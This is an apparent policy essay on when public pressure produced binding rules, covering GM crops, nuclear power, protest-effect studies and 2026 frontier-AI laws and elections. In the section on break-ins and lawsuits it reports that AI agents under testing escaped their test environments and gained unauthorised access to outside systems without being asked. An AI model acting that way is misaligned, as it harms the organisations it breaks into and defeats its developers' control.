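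This objection is serious, but it applies only to reactors that would have run and displaced coal. A reactor that a utility cancelled because nobody needed its electricity would have displaced little. The objection is strongest where opponents delayed or closed a plant whose power the region would have used. Those opponents could answer that they were also trying to prevent an accident much worse than Three Mile Island, though that possible benefit is harder to measure than the deaths from coal.

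### How Europe stopped approving modified crops

European campaigners had an easier target in genetically modified crops. The first ones helped farmers control weeds and insects but offered shoppers almost nothing, so shoppers gave up very little by refusing them. In the mid-1980s most Europeans had not heard of the technology, and environmental groups' early appeals to officials had little effect.

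European opposition to genetically modified crops grew after 1996. In March of that year the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of saying beef was safe. Shipments of modified crops reached Europe the same year, and in February 1997 Scottish scientists presented Dolly, a cloned sheep. Campaigners had been stepping up their work, and newspapers became more hostile to the crops, although neither the disease nor the sheep was evidence against them. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

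Austria and Luxembourg banned a genetically modified maize in early 1997, soon after the EU had approved it. Friends of the Earth and other groups pressed retailers with leaflets and publicity, and Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, dropped modified ingredients in March 1998. Other large chains had followed by the spring of 1999. The retailers reinforced a change in policy that national governments had already started, by removing much of the market for modified ingredients. A supermarket could switch to conventional ingredients at a modest cost, so the risk of losing even a minority of its customers gave it reason to switch.

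Some activists destroyed crops in trial fields, often secretly, to make research more expensive. Security for one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. The number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, although companies also had less reason to test crops they could not sell.

The EU's voting rules at the time allowed a few governments to block approvals of genetically modified crops for every member country. When countries disagreed about a new crop, its supporters needed a large weighted majority in the Council of national governments. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would oppose new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and on tracing modified ingredients. Together they held 30 of the Council's 87 votes, and 26 were enough to block approval. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could have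 forced some approvals through but chose to wait. The EU approved no new genetically modified crop between October 1998 and May 2004, although it had passed no law stopping approvals.

The halt gave its supporters leverage over the laws that followed. Companies wanted approvals to resume, and the Commission wanted one set of rules instead of scattered national bans. A 2001 directive tightened environmental assessment, required monitoring after a crop went on sale and limited approvals to ten years. Regulations adopted in 2003 required a label on food if more than 0.9% of an ingredient came from a modified crop, even when processing had removed all trace of the altered DNA. These rules were binding, and the governments that had blocked approvals had explicitly demanded labelling and traceability.

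Even without a campaign, mad cow disease would probably have made Europeans more cautious about new foods, and some labelling law would have been likely, but a halt of more than five years would have been much less likely. The campaigners had help from Green parties in several governments, and no government feared that refusing modified maize would leave it militarily weaker than a rival.

The rules had much less effect outside Europe. By 2018 farmers in the EU were growing genetically modified crops on only about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. European livestock still ate large amounts of imported modified soya, and meat from those animals needed no label. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay.

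The campaign succeeded even though the scientific consensus is that approved genetically modified crops are as safe to eat as conventional ones. Many plant scientists regard Europe's rules as a costly mistake, but supporters of labelling answer that shoppers were entitled to choose for reasons other than safety.

### Rewriting the rules for gene editing

The 2001 law also became outdated, because it regulated plants by how breeders had altered them. Newer techniques can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants came under the same law as older modified crops, even when the change could have occurred naturally.

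The EU adopted separate rules for plants made with new genomic techniques on 17 June 2026, three years after the Commission proposed them. The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* describes two categories. Plants whose changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding are treated like conventional plants once a check confirms this. Their seed must carry a label, but food made from them need not. Plants with more complex changes still need a risk assessment, approval and a label. Organic farmers may not use either kind.

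AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) reports that large seed companies had long wanted this approach, and that campaign groups call it deregulation through the back door. The regulation entered into force in July 2026, but most of it will not apply until 2028. Crops with genes from unrelated species, including those that European campaigners fought in the 1990s, remain under the older, stricter law.

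## What separated the episodes that produced rules from those that did not?

European campaigners against genetically modified crops won binding rules without a disaster and against most scientific opinion, but the nuclear freeze campaign did not win a binding freeze even though polls showed large majorities in favor. Two kinds of research can help explain such differences. Statistical studies cover many protests or many years but measure each campaign crudely. Comparisons of individual episodes use much richer evidence, but there are too few episodes to separate one cause from another.

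### Does protest change policy on its own?

Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, compared the American movements for ecology, against nuclear power and for peace between 1975 and 1995. He counted the protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the New York Times, including demonstrations, blockades and violent actions but not lawsuits or public statements.

He measured policy mostly through budgets. For the ecology movement, he used the Environmental Protection Agency's share of federal spending and the environment's share of state spending. For the peace movement, he used defence's share of federal spending. For nuclear power, he used its share of electricity production and the number of reactor construction permits. He then checked whether policy moved the way campaigners wanted after years with more protest.

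Giugni tested three models. In the direct model, protest changes policy by itself. In the indirect model, protesters first win over politicians or the public, who then bring about the change. In the joint model, protest works only when it coincides with sympathetic politicians or favourable public opinion.

| How protest might work | Ecology | Nuclear power | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | No effect | No effect | No effect |
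| Indirectly, through politicians or the public | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Jointly with sympathetic politicians | Effect | No effect | No effect |
| Jointly with favourable opinion | No effect | Weak effect | No effect |
| Jointly with both | Effect | Weak effect | No effect |

Defence's share of spending rose after years with more peace protests, most likely because Reagan's military build-up provoked the protests and took several years to show up fully in the budget. Politicians also made more statements supporting peace after such years, which fits the evidence that the freeze movement changed what Reagan said more than what his negotiators offered. Giugni expected the peace movement to have the hardest task, because foreign governments limit what a country can concede on defence and because governments see military power as a core interest.

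The evidence for the joint model is weaker than it looks in the table. Giugni had at most 20 yearly figures for each test, too few to control for other influences. Of the 25 joint relationships he tested, six were significant by his most lenient standard, five of them in the direction campaigners wanted, but two or three would be expected by chance. He measured joint effects by multiplying protest by support, without also including each one separately, so support alone could have produced part of the result. The relationship between politicians' supportive statements and the federal environmental budget measured 0.37 for the statements alone and 0.48 for the statements combined with protest, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Giugni points out that adding controls usually shrinks an effect, so his simple method probably overstated the effects of protest. His finding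 that protest had no direct effect is therefore more convincing than his finding of joint effects.

### Thirty periods in three countries

*The Policy Impact of Social Movements* (Giugni and Yamasaki, 2009) reanalyses the American data, along with data from Italy and Switzerland, using a different method, qualitative comparative analysis. This method looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome, whereas a regression estimates the average effect of each condition. The study covers 30 periods in which a movement was unusually active or unusually quiet. For each period, it records whether there was strong protest, favourable opinion and allies in parliament, and whether policy later changed.

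The next step in the method is to remove conditions that make no difference. The Italian ecology movement of 1984–88 had strong protest and favourable opinion but no allies. The Swiss ecology movement of 1985–86 had strong protest but neither favourable opinion nor allies. Policy changed in both countries, so favourable opinion is removed, and the remaining explanation is strong protest combined with a lack of allies.

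Giugni and Yamasaki conclude that protest never changed policy without help from other conditions, as the joint model predicts. Their own coding fits this conclusion poorly. They recorded policy changes after the Swiss ecology protests of 1985–86 and the American ones of 1987–90, but recorded neither favourable opinion nor allies in either period. The American case also shows how much a yes-or-no cutoff can matter. Democrats held 59% of the seats in Congress in those years, which was too few to count as having allies. In a separate comparison of countries, American opinion in the same years was classified as favourable instead of unfavourable because the cutoff was different.

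The results for nuclear power are easier to interpret. In Italy, the 1986 Chernobyl accident set off strong protests and hardened public opinion against nuclear power, and most of the parties that had supported it changed sides before a referendum the next year. In Switzerland, protest had faded by the late 1980s, but public opinion was hostile and left-wing parties held about a quarter of the seats. Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium in 1990. Hostile public opinion was the one condition present in both countries, and both let the public vote directly on the question.

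The United States had strong anti-nuclear protest, favourable public opinion and allies in 1977–79, yet the case counts as a failure because nuclear output did not fall within five years. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by then, but output did not reflect this because reactors ordered earlier were still opening.

### Do protests help pass environmental laws?

Jon Agnone, a sociologist, reached a more favourable result by counting laws. He studied 406 pro-environmental bills that Congress passed between 1960 and 1994. According to the University of Washington, where he was a doctoral student, each protest was associated with about 2.2% more such bills passed, so a year with 20 protests would see about 44% more. Public opinion by itself had little effect. Agnone argued that most politicians know voters favour environmental protection but ignore this until protesters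 draw attention to it. Grist's *Where does our power originate* describes the version he published in 2007, which extended the period to 1998.

Other political conditions mattered more than a single protest. A bill's chance of passing was 75% higher when Democrats controlled both chambers, and more than 200% higher in an election year. Agnone attributed the election-year increase to voters paying closer attention before an election. A simpler explanation is that unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so members pass many of them in the second year, which is always an election year.

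Agnone and Giugni could both be right, because a law can tighten a standard without giving the Environmental Protection Agency a larger share of the budget. Agnone's conclusion that protest worked and lobbying did not is harder to reconcile with *Friends or Foes*, which followed more than 12,000 environmental bills from 1973 to 1996, including the great majority that failed. Bills became law faster when there were more environmental lobbying organisations, but protest by constituents made no difference. Sponsors with moderate voting records also did better than those with extreme ones. *Friends or Foes* is better evidence on why particular bills pass, because Agnone's count of successful bills cannot show how they differed from those that failed.

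Agnone's idea that protest amplifies public opinion also found little support in a wider test. Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters (2021), in *The public, the protester, and the bill*, studied four Western democracies over almost 40 years. Legislators responded to the priorities people gave in surveys, but protest had no direct effect on legislative agendas and amplified public priorities only on a few very specific issues.

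Petrow, in *The Role of Social Movements in the Macro Political System*, objects that most researchers look for the effect of one movement on one policy. He analyzed all liberal protests in the United States from 1972 to 1995 together and found that they moved public opinion and Senate activity in a liberal direction. Those shifts in turn made the laws Congress passed more liberal. The substantial effects came from the best-attended protests. If he is right, a campaign may help like-minded campaigns even if it doesn't win its own demand, but that cannot explain why Congress ordered car standards and rejected a freeze.

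### What the counts leave out

Protest counts drawn from newspapers miss much of the pressure that mattered in the episodes above. The University of Geneva's *Social Protest and Policy Change*, which describes Giugni's data, lists one newspaper for each country, and only the Monday edition for Italy and Switzerland. A small blockade and the march of June 1982 each count as one event. Nader's campaign, which involved no marches, would have scored zero, as would the lawsuits that forced officials to act on DDT.

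Budgets are a poor measure of safety standards. The order banning most uses of DDT cost the government little, and the 1963 test ban did not limit what either superpower could spend on weapons. Kolb's *Protest and Opportunities* shows how much the choice of measure can affect a conclusion. Two scholars studied the American civil rights movement's influence on equal employment law. The one who counted the bills' sponsors in Congress found that protest had no influence, while the one who scored how comprehensive the bills were found a strong influence.

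Researchers also tend to study famous movements, many of which are famous because they succeeded. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 54 analyses of movements published between 2001 and 2009. Fifty found some positive influence, though in 47 of them it depended on other circumstances. Little or no influence was found in only 3 of the 24 analyses of the three movements with the most press coverage (labour, Black civil rights and feminism), compared with 13 of the 30 analyses of other movements. Kolb notes that scholars have repeatedly compared the large antinuclear movements of France, Germany, Sweden and the United States but neglected Denmark, Ireland and Luxembourg, where campaigners prevented any nuclear plant from being built.

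None of these studies estimates what would have happened without protest in a particular episode. A researcher who has taken part in protests about AI tried to do so informally, after two to four hours of reading on each case. Each estimate is the number of percentage points by which protest raised the probability of an outcome.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest |
|---|---|
| Europe's halt on modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 points |
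| Reagan's move towards the freeze movement's position | 20–40 points |
| The nuclear treaties that followed | 5–15 points |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011–23 | 10–30 points |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 points |

These figures are informed guesses with no calculation behind them, and another reader of the same histories could choose quite different ones. Their order is more useful, and it matches the more detailed evidence that campaigners did more to cause Europe's halt than to bring about the 1987 missile treaty. *Do Protests Work?*, a critical review of the research, puts 90% confidence in the claim that protest works in certain contexts but finds it unclear how far the results apply elsewhere.

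### Eight conditions compared

The episodes themselves suggest eight conditions that may have helped pressure produce a binding rule:

- Victims: the harm was visible, and people could identify who had suffered it.
- Remedy: campaigners or officials had a remedy specific enough to write into law.
- Allies: sympathetic officials had authority over the decision.
- Experts: expert support for the rule survived attack.
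- Industry: the industry was discredited or divided, or wanted a single national rule.
- Venue: outsiders could get a decision from a body with the power to make one.
- Low cost: the rule did not threaten the state's military or strategic position.
- Machinery: deadlines, citizen suits or permanent organisations kept up the pressure after public attention faded.

The entries in the table are judgements. A dash means that the condition doesn't apply or that the evidence is too thin to judge.

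| Episode | Victims | Remedy | Allies | Experts | Industry | Venue | Low cost | Machinery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug safety, 1938 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Binding |
| Drug effectiveness, 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Binding |
| Atmospheric test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | No | Partly | Partly | Binding |
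| Car safety, 1966 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Binding |
| DDT, 1972 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding |
| California's reactor halt, 1976 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding |
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, 1977 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding |
| Modified crops in Europe, from 1999 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding |
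| Recombinant DNA in Congress, 1977–78 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No statute |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980s | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | No | No | Partly | Symbolic votes |
| US gun-show checks | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Defeated |

Several entries are debatable. DDT gets only "partly" for allies because Ruckelshaus, who eventually ordered the ban, began the process under a court order. It gets "yes" for expert support, although the hearing examiner disagreed, because the government's advisers had repeatedly recommended a phase-out.

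The "no" for experts on European crops refers to the consensus that approved crops are safe to eat. That consensus does less to weaken the case for the labelling rules, which did not depend on the crops being unsafe. In Cambridge, scientists disagreed about the research, but few objected to the NIH guidelines that the city made compulsory. Many did object to the licensing commission that Senator Kennedy proposed, so the same technology has different entries for the city and for Congress.

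The "yes" for industry in the congressional DNA case fits the pattern least well. The universities wanted one national rule, which should have helped a bill to pass, but Kennedy and the environmental groups refused to give up stricter local rules in exchange. Campaigners did accept such trades in the pesticide laws of 1972 and 1996. An industry's desire for uniform rules helps campaigners only if they will accept something the industry wants in return.

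### Car safety and the nuclear freeze

Many more people campaigned for the freeze than for the 1966 car safety act, but only the car campaign produced a binding rule, so the number of supporters cannot explain the difference. Both campaigns faced hostility from powerful opponents, so that cannot explain it either.

The clearest difference was who had the authority to act. Congress and a president who wanted a law could set car safety standards without any foreign government's consent. A nuclear freeze needed a treaty with the Soviet Union, and its supporters won only nonbinding votes.

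The remedies also differed in how easily officials could apply them. An engineer could test a steering column in a laboratory, but the freeze was much harder to verify, even though voters could understand it more easily.

Car standards and a nuclear freeze also carried different strategic risks. A car standard applied to all manufacturers selling in the American market, so a company that complied did not lose sales to one that ignored the rule. Reagan could argue that a freeze would weaken the American position in negotiations. Whether or not he was right, car makers had no equally serious argument against safety standards.

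These differences affected what happened to each proposal in Congress. The House strengthened the car bill after the General Motors scandal, but it weakened the freeze resolution until members could vote for both the resolution and the MX missile. Reagan could offer voters an alternative to the freeze because he had the authority to negotiate arms reductions, while General Motors had no comparable way to adopt Nader's cause as its own.

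The two campaigns also differed in whether people were already dying and whether experts agreed on the remedy. Road accidents killed people every day, while the freeze was meant to prevent a war that had not happened. Researchers broadly agreed that better car interiors would save lives, but specialists in nuclear strategy disagreed about whether a freeze would make war less likely. Because the two episodes differ on almost every condition, comparing them cannot show which difference was decisive.

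The MX missile offers a narrower comparison with the freeze, because the campaigners, the president and public opinion were largely the same. Congress didn't need Soviet consent to refuse to pay for the missile, and it helped reduce the number deployed. This suggests that the need for agreement from Reagan and the Soviet government was a large part of the freeze's difficulty. The comparison is imperfect, because members of Congress also had reasons unrelated to the freeze for opposing the MX.

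### Which conditions look necessary?

A specific remedy comes closest to being a necessary condition. All eight episodes that ended in a binding rule had one. The steamboat law of 1838, which never defined a safe boiler, shows how little a law may achieve without one. Hindsight may affect this judgment, since any remedy looks specific enough to legislate once a legislature has done so. But gun-show checks and the recombinant DNA bills also offered specific remedies and failed, so a remedy can be judged specific even when it isn't enacted, and specificity is clearly not sufficient.

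Campaigners also needed either officials who were willing to act or a formal way to force a decision. In most of the successful episodes, officials with power over the decision wanted to act, as Ribicoff did in 1966 and as five governments did when they blocked European crop approvals in 1999. In the DDT case, a court made unwilling officials act. Each route can therefore partly make up for the lack of the other. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed the test ban although outsiders had no formal way to force a decision, and the opponents of DDT won their first important rulings while the responsible department still opposed them.

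The statistical studies partly support this reading. Giugni found that the ecology movement had some effect only when politicians spoke in its favour. But most of these studies measure allies by counting a party's seats, which is a poor guide to whether anyone in that party can get a rule adopted. Kefauver belonged to the majority party, yet he was losing control of his drug bill before the thalidomide story broke.

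Visible victims helped but were not essential. Cambridge, California and the European Union all adopted binding rules before the technology was known to have hurt anyone there. Victims seem to have affected the timing and content of rules more than whether they were adopted. The elixir deaths of 1937, for example, sped up a stalled bill and led Congress to add a safety test for new drugs.

Expert support also helped but was not essential, as Europe's crop rules show. It probably matters more when the decision-maker has to give reasons. The DDT ban had to survive review in court, whereas a supermarket could drop genetically modified ingredients without having to defend the choice there. Campaigners without strong expert support may therefore have more success with shops and voters than with regulators.

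Rules became stricter or easier to pass when an industry was discredited or divided, but opponents of DDT and California's reactors won against industries that still resisted.

The importance of lasting machinery, such as deadlines and permanent organisations, is harder to judge, partly because the new rule often creates it. The deadlines in the 1966 car act, for example, could not have caused Congress to pass it. Permanent organisations that exist before a law are better evidence. *Movement Organizations, Synergistic Tactics and Environmental Public Policy* (Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy, 2010) linked several kinds of activity to congressional attention to environmental issues between 1961 and 1990, and singled out the growth of national organisations. The finding on lobbying groups in *Friends or Foes* points the same way. However, the freeze movement also included experienced national organisations,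 and the National Rifle Association shows that a permanent organisation can be just as useful for blocking a rule.

In the successful cases, machinery often made delay work against those resisting new rules. Cambridge's moratorium, Europe's halt on approvals and the 1992 pesticide ruling all gave universities or companies a reason to want a decision. By contrast, when Congress did nothing about recombinant DNA, private companies remained free of any federal statute. Delay also favoured the opponents of the freeze and of gun-show checks.

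We cannot use these cases to separate the effect of threatening a state's military position from the effect of needing foreign consent, because only the two nuclear weapons campaigns threatened that position, and both also needed Soviet agreement. The test ban treaty was reached under those conditions, but its negotiators had reduced the military sacrifice by leaving out underground tests. In none of the eleven episodes did a country accept a large military disadvantage on its own because the public demanded it.

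Eleven episodes are also too few to separate the effects of eight yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in 256 ways. Kolb repeats a standard warning that each observation can support at most one inference, and several of these conditions tend to occur together. Officials who want a rule usually have staff who can draft a specific remedy, and other officials can support those officials more safely when the industry is discredited. The episodes do show that a campaign can succeed without visible victims or without a defeated industry, because one clear example is enough to establish each claim. They are much weaker evidence that a specific remedy and an official with authority will be enough next time.

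## What has public pressure on frontier AI produced so far?

By December 2026 California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had binding rules for the companies that build frontier AI, but the U.S. Congress had passed none. Many Americans had also become hostile to the industry, but the dates give only limited support to the idea that public anger produced the state laws. California and New York acted in 2025, and Illinois legislators had approved their bill by June 2026, before the break-ins by AI agents, the main lawsuits and most of the local votes against data centres.

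### What Americans told pollsters

In a Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). Just before the November elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) described another poll, in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems that far exceed human abilities.

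Almost anyone can support "guardrails", because the word covers everything from publishing a safety plan to banning a model. Legislators can therefore conclude from the 91% figure that voters want some rule, but not which rule they want.

AI also mattered less to voters than other issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that living costs ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey before the election. On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

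### Forty wins out of forty-one

Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, provoked a much stronger reaction. In a poll that EconoTimes also cited, 72% opposed having one in their community. On 3 November 2026, the side that wanted limits won 40 of 41 local ballot contests about data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists the measures.

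| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans on data centres | 5 | Approved |
| Partial bans | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statements of support | 7 | Defeated |
| Permission to build on particular land | 5 | Defeated |
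| Terms for a village's talks with a developer | 1 | Defeated |
| Review of large developments in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Defeated |

Only the Harwood result favoured developers. Nine of the other 40 contests were non-binding, but most of the rest had real effects. Grove City, Ohio, for example, now requires a public vote on any development that would cover more than 50 acres or exceed set limits on electricity and water use.

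A poll taken after the same election seems to contradict these results. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) quotes Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, as saying that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" when his firm asked people what drove their vote. But when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, people named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

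The two results are compatible because a ballot measure on a single subject does not test how much that subject matters to voters compared with others. In a race for Congress, a mild dislike of data centres competes with views on prices, health care and the president, just as support for background checks on gun buyers does. The 1% figure may also understate the effect of data centres, since a voter angry about rising electricity bills would probably name the economy instead.

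The 40 wins aren't a national sample either. About half of the 41 contests were in Ohio, and most took place where residents were already fighting over a project. Still, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between the Democratic and Republican areas that voted for restrictions, which suggests the opposition crosses party lines.

These measures limit where companies can build data centres, but none sets a safety standard for AI. Residents supported them largely because of concerns about electricity bills, water use and environmental damage. A company that loses a vote in Ohio can build in another state and train the same model. New York's fight against the Shoreham reactor had a similar limit, because it stopped one plant without making any other plant safer. If enough places refused data centres, computing would become scarcer and more expensive, which could slow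 AI development, but forty local contests are too few to do that.

### Company money on both sides

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the rules by giving money to super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. These groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

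| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Light regulation under one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each) and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, among others | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among others |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

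Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's frontier AI law, lost the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore defeated Bores without electing an opponent of regulation. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular the industry was.

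In South Carolina, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans either network backed in close races also lost. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

These defeats show that the money did not buy much protection, but they are weak evidence that AI decided the races. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, and by 5 November they had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures. Many Republicans would have lost without any argument about AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, is more willing to credit anger over data centres for Democratic victories in key races. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, noted that the governors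 of Texas and Pennsylvania had both become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, though he had not seen their private polling. One governor lost and the other won.

The spending on both sides also complicates any claim about public pressure. Public First campaigned for stricter rules, but much of its money came from Anthropic, an AI company that may want rules that suit its own business as well as ones that protect the public. Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it went to elections. Unlike the car makers of 1965, the AI industry was publicly divided over regulation before any federal law passed.

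### Break-ins and lawsuits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had left test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Nobody had asked the agents to attack these outside targets.

The break-ins gave campaigners their first documented cases of AI systems acting outside their developers' control. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that hypothetical risks became "serious, documented concerns" in the year after California passed its frontier AI law. Unlike the elixir deaths and thalidomide, however, the break-ins left no injured people whom the public could picture.

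Two lawsuits followed in November. California sued OpenAI, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. That case is not public pressure in the sense used here, because a state government brought it. Public Citizen and other nonprofits brought the other case, which does count. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal.

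The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the technology. Opponents of DDT had a pesticide statute that specified when officials should start a review, but a general law on business practices gives a judge much less guidance on when an AI model is too dangerous to build.

Lawsuits can also discourage companies from slowing development. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

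### Why California vetoed one bill and signed another

California nearly adopted a much stricter rule in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and at least $100 million of computing to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, known as a "kill switch", and owners of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry.

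Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed another AI law a year later, and company opposition to SB 1047's costs and liabilities explains the difference better than his stated objection does. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". That argument is reasonable, but the law he signed used the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and reserved its main duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

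After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on frontier AI policy. They published it in June 2025 and recommended more transparency, outside testing and protection for employees who report dangers. Wiener had introduced a milder bill, SB 53, that January. He amended it in July to incorporate the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The state defines these to include incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report before releasing a frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote.

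The law is binding, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just reaches the revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers. The law's supporters defend its mildness as a way to learn. Ziosi describes it as "trust but verify", because companies design their own precautions and the government collects evidence that can inform stricter rules later.

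### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December only after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* compares the two versions.

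| | As the legislature passed it | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Companies with the main duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |

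The amended Act is still stricter than SB 53 in some respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and it lets a state agency write further reporting rules. But unlike SB 53, it has no whistleblower protection.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The act requires large developers to hire outside auditors, a requirement that legislators in California and New York had dropped. The auditors must report violations they find and can face penalties themselves.

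*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and voluntary rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. The sequence supports this finding. Bills also lost their most controversial provisions as they advanced. After SB 53 passed, the New York and Massachusetts bills moved closer to it.

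A rule that copies existing practice can still matter, because a company can drop a voluntary safety policy when it becomes inconvenient. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point, since the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Still, none of these laws specifies how safe a model must be. They require developers to set and publish their own limits, much as if the 1966 car act had only required each manufacturer to describe its brakes.

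### Europe's wider duties

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers more models and more kinds of harm. It places basic duties on developers of general-purpose models, and four stricter ones on developers whose models took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. Those developers must test the models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. Officials can extend the stricter duties to a smaller model if they think it poses similar dangers.

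As adopted, the Act applied these duties from August 2025 and allowed fines for breaches from August 2026. A separate, voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with these mandatory duties. It calls for outside evaluation unless a model is similar to one already judged safe enough or the developer cannot find a suitable expert. Companies complained that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped write the code, replied that they should not "grade their own homework".

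Public campaigning does not seem to have been the main cause of these duties. European officials were already negotiating the Act when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, then hurried to extend it to such models. CSIS found that national governments were reluctant to regulate frontier developers from the start. Many of the same companies, academics and civil society groups took part in both the European and American negotiations, which helps explain why the results look alike.

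### Voluntary promises in Washington

The Trump administration spent most of 2025 trying to prevent such rules. In December, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His position softened after April 2026, when Anthropic said its Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own and gave only a limited set of organisations access to it. The White House briefly considered requiring government review of models before release, but the order it issued in June set up a voluntary scheme in which companies could give officials early access to their models.

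CSIS points out that no authority could have forced Anthropic to restrict Mythos. A different company might have released a similar model for commercial reasons without breaking any American law.

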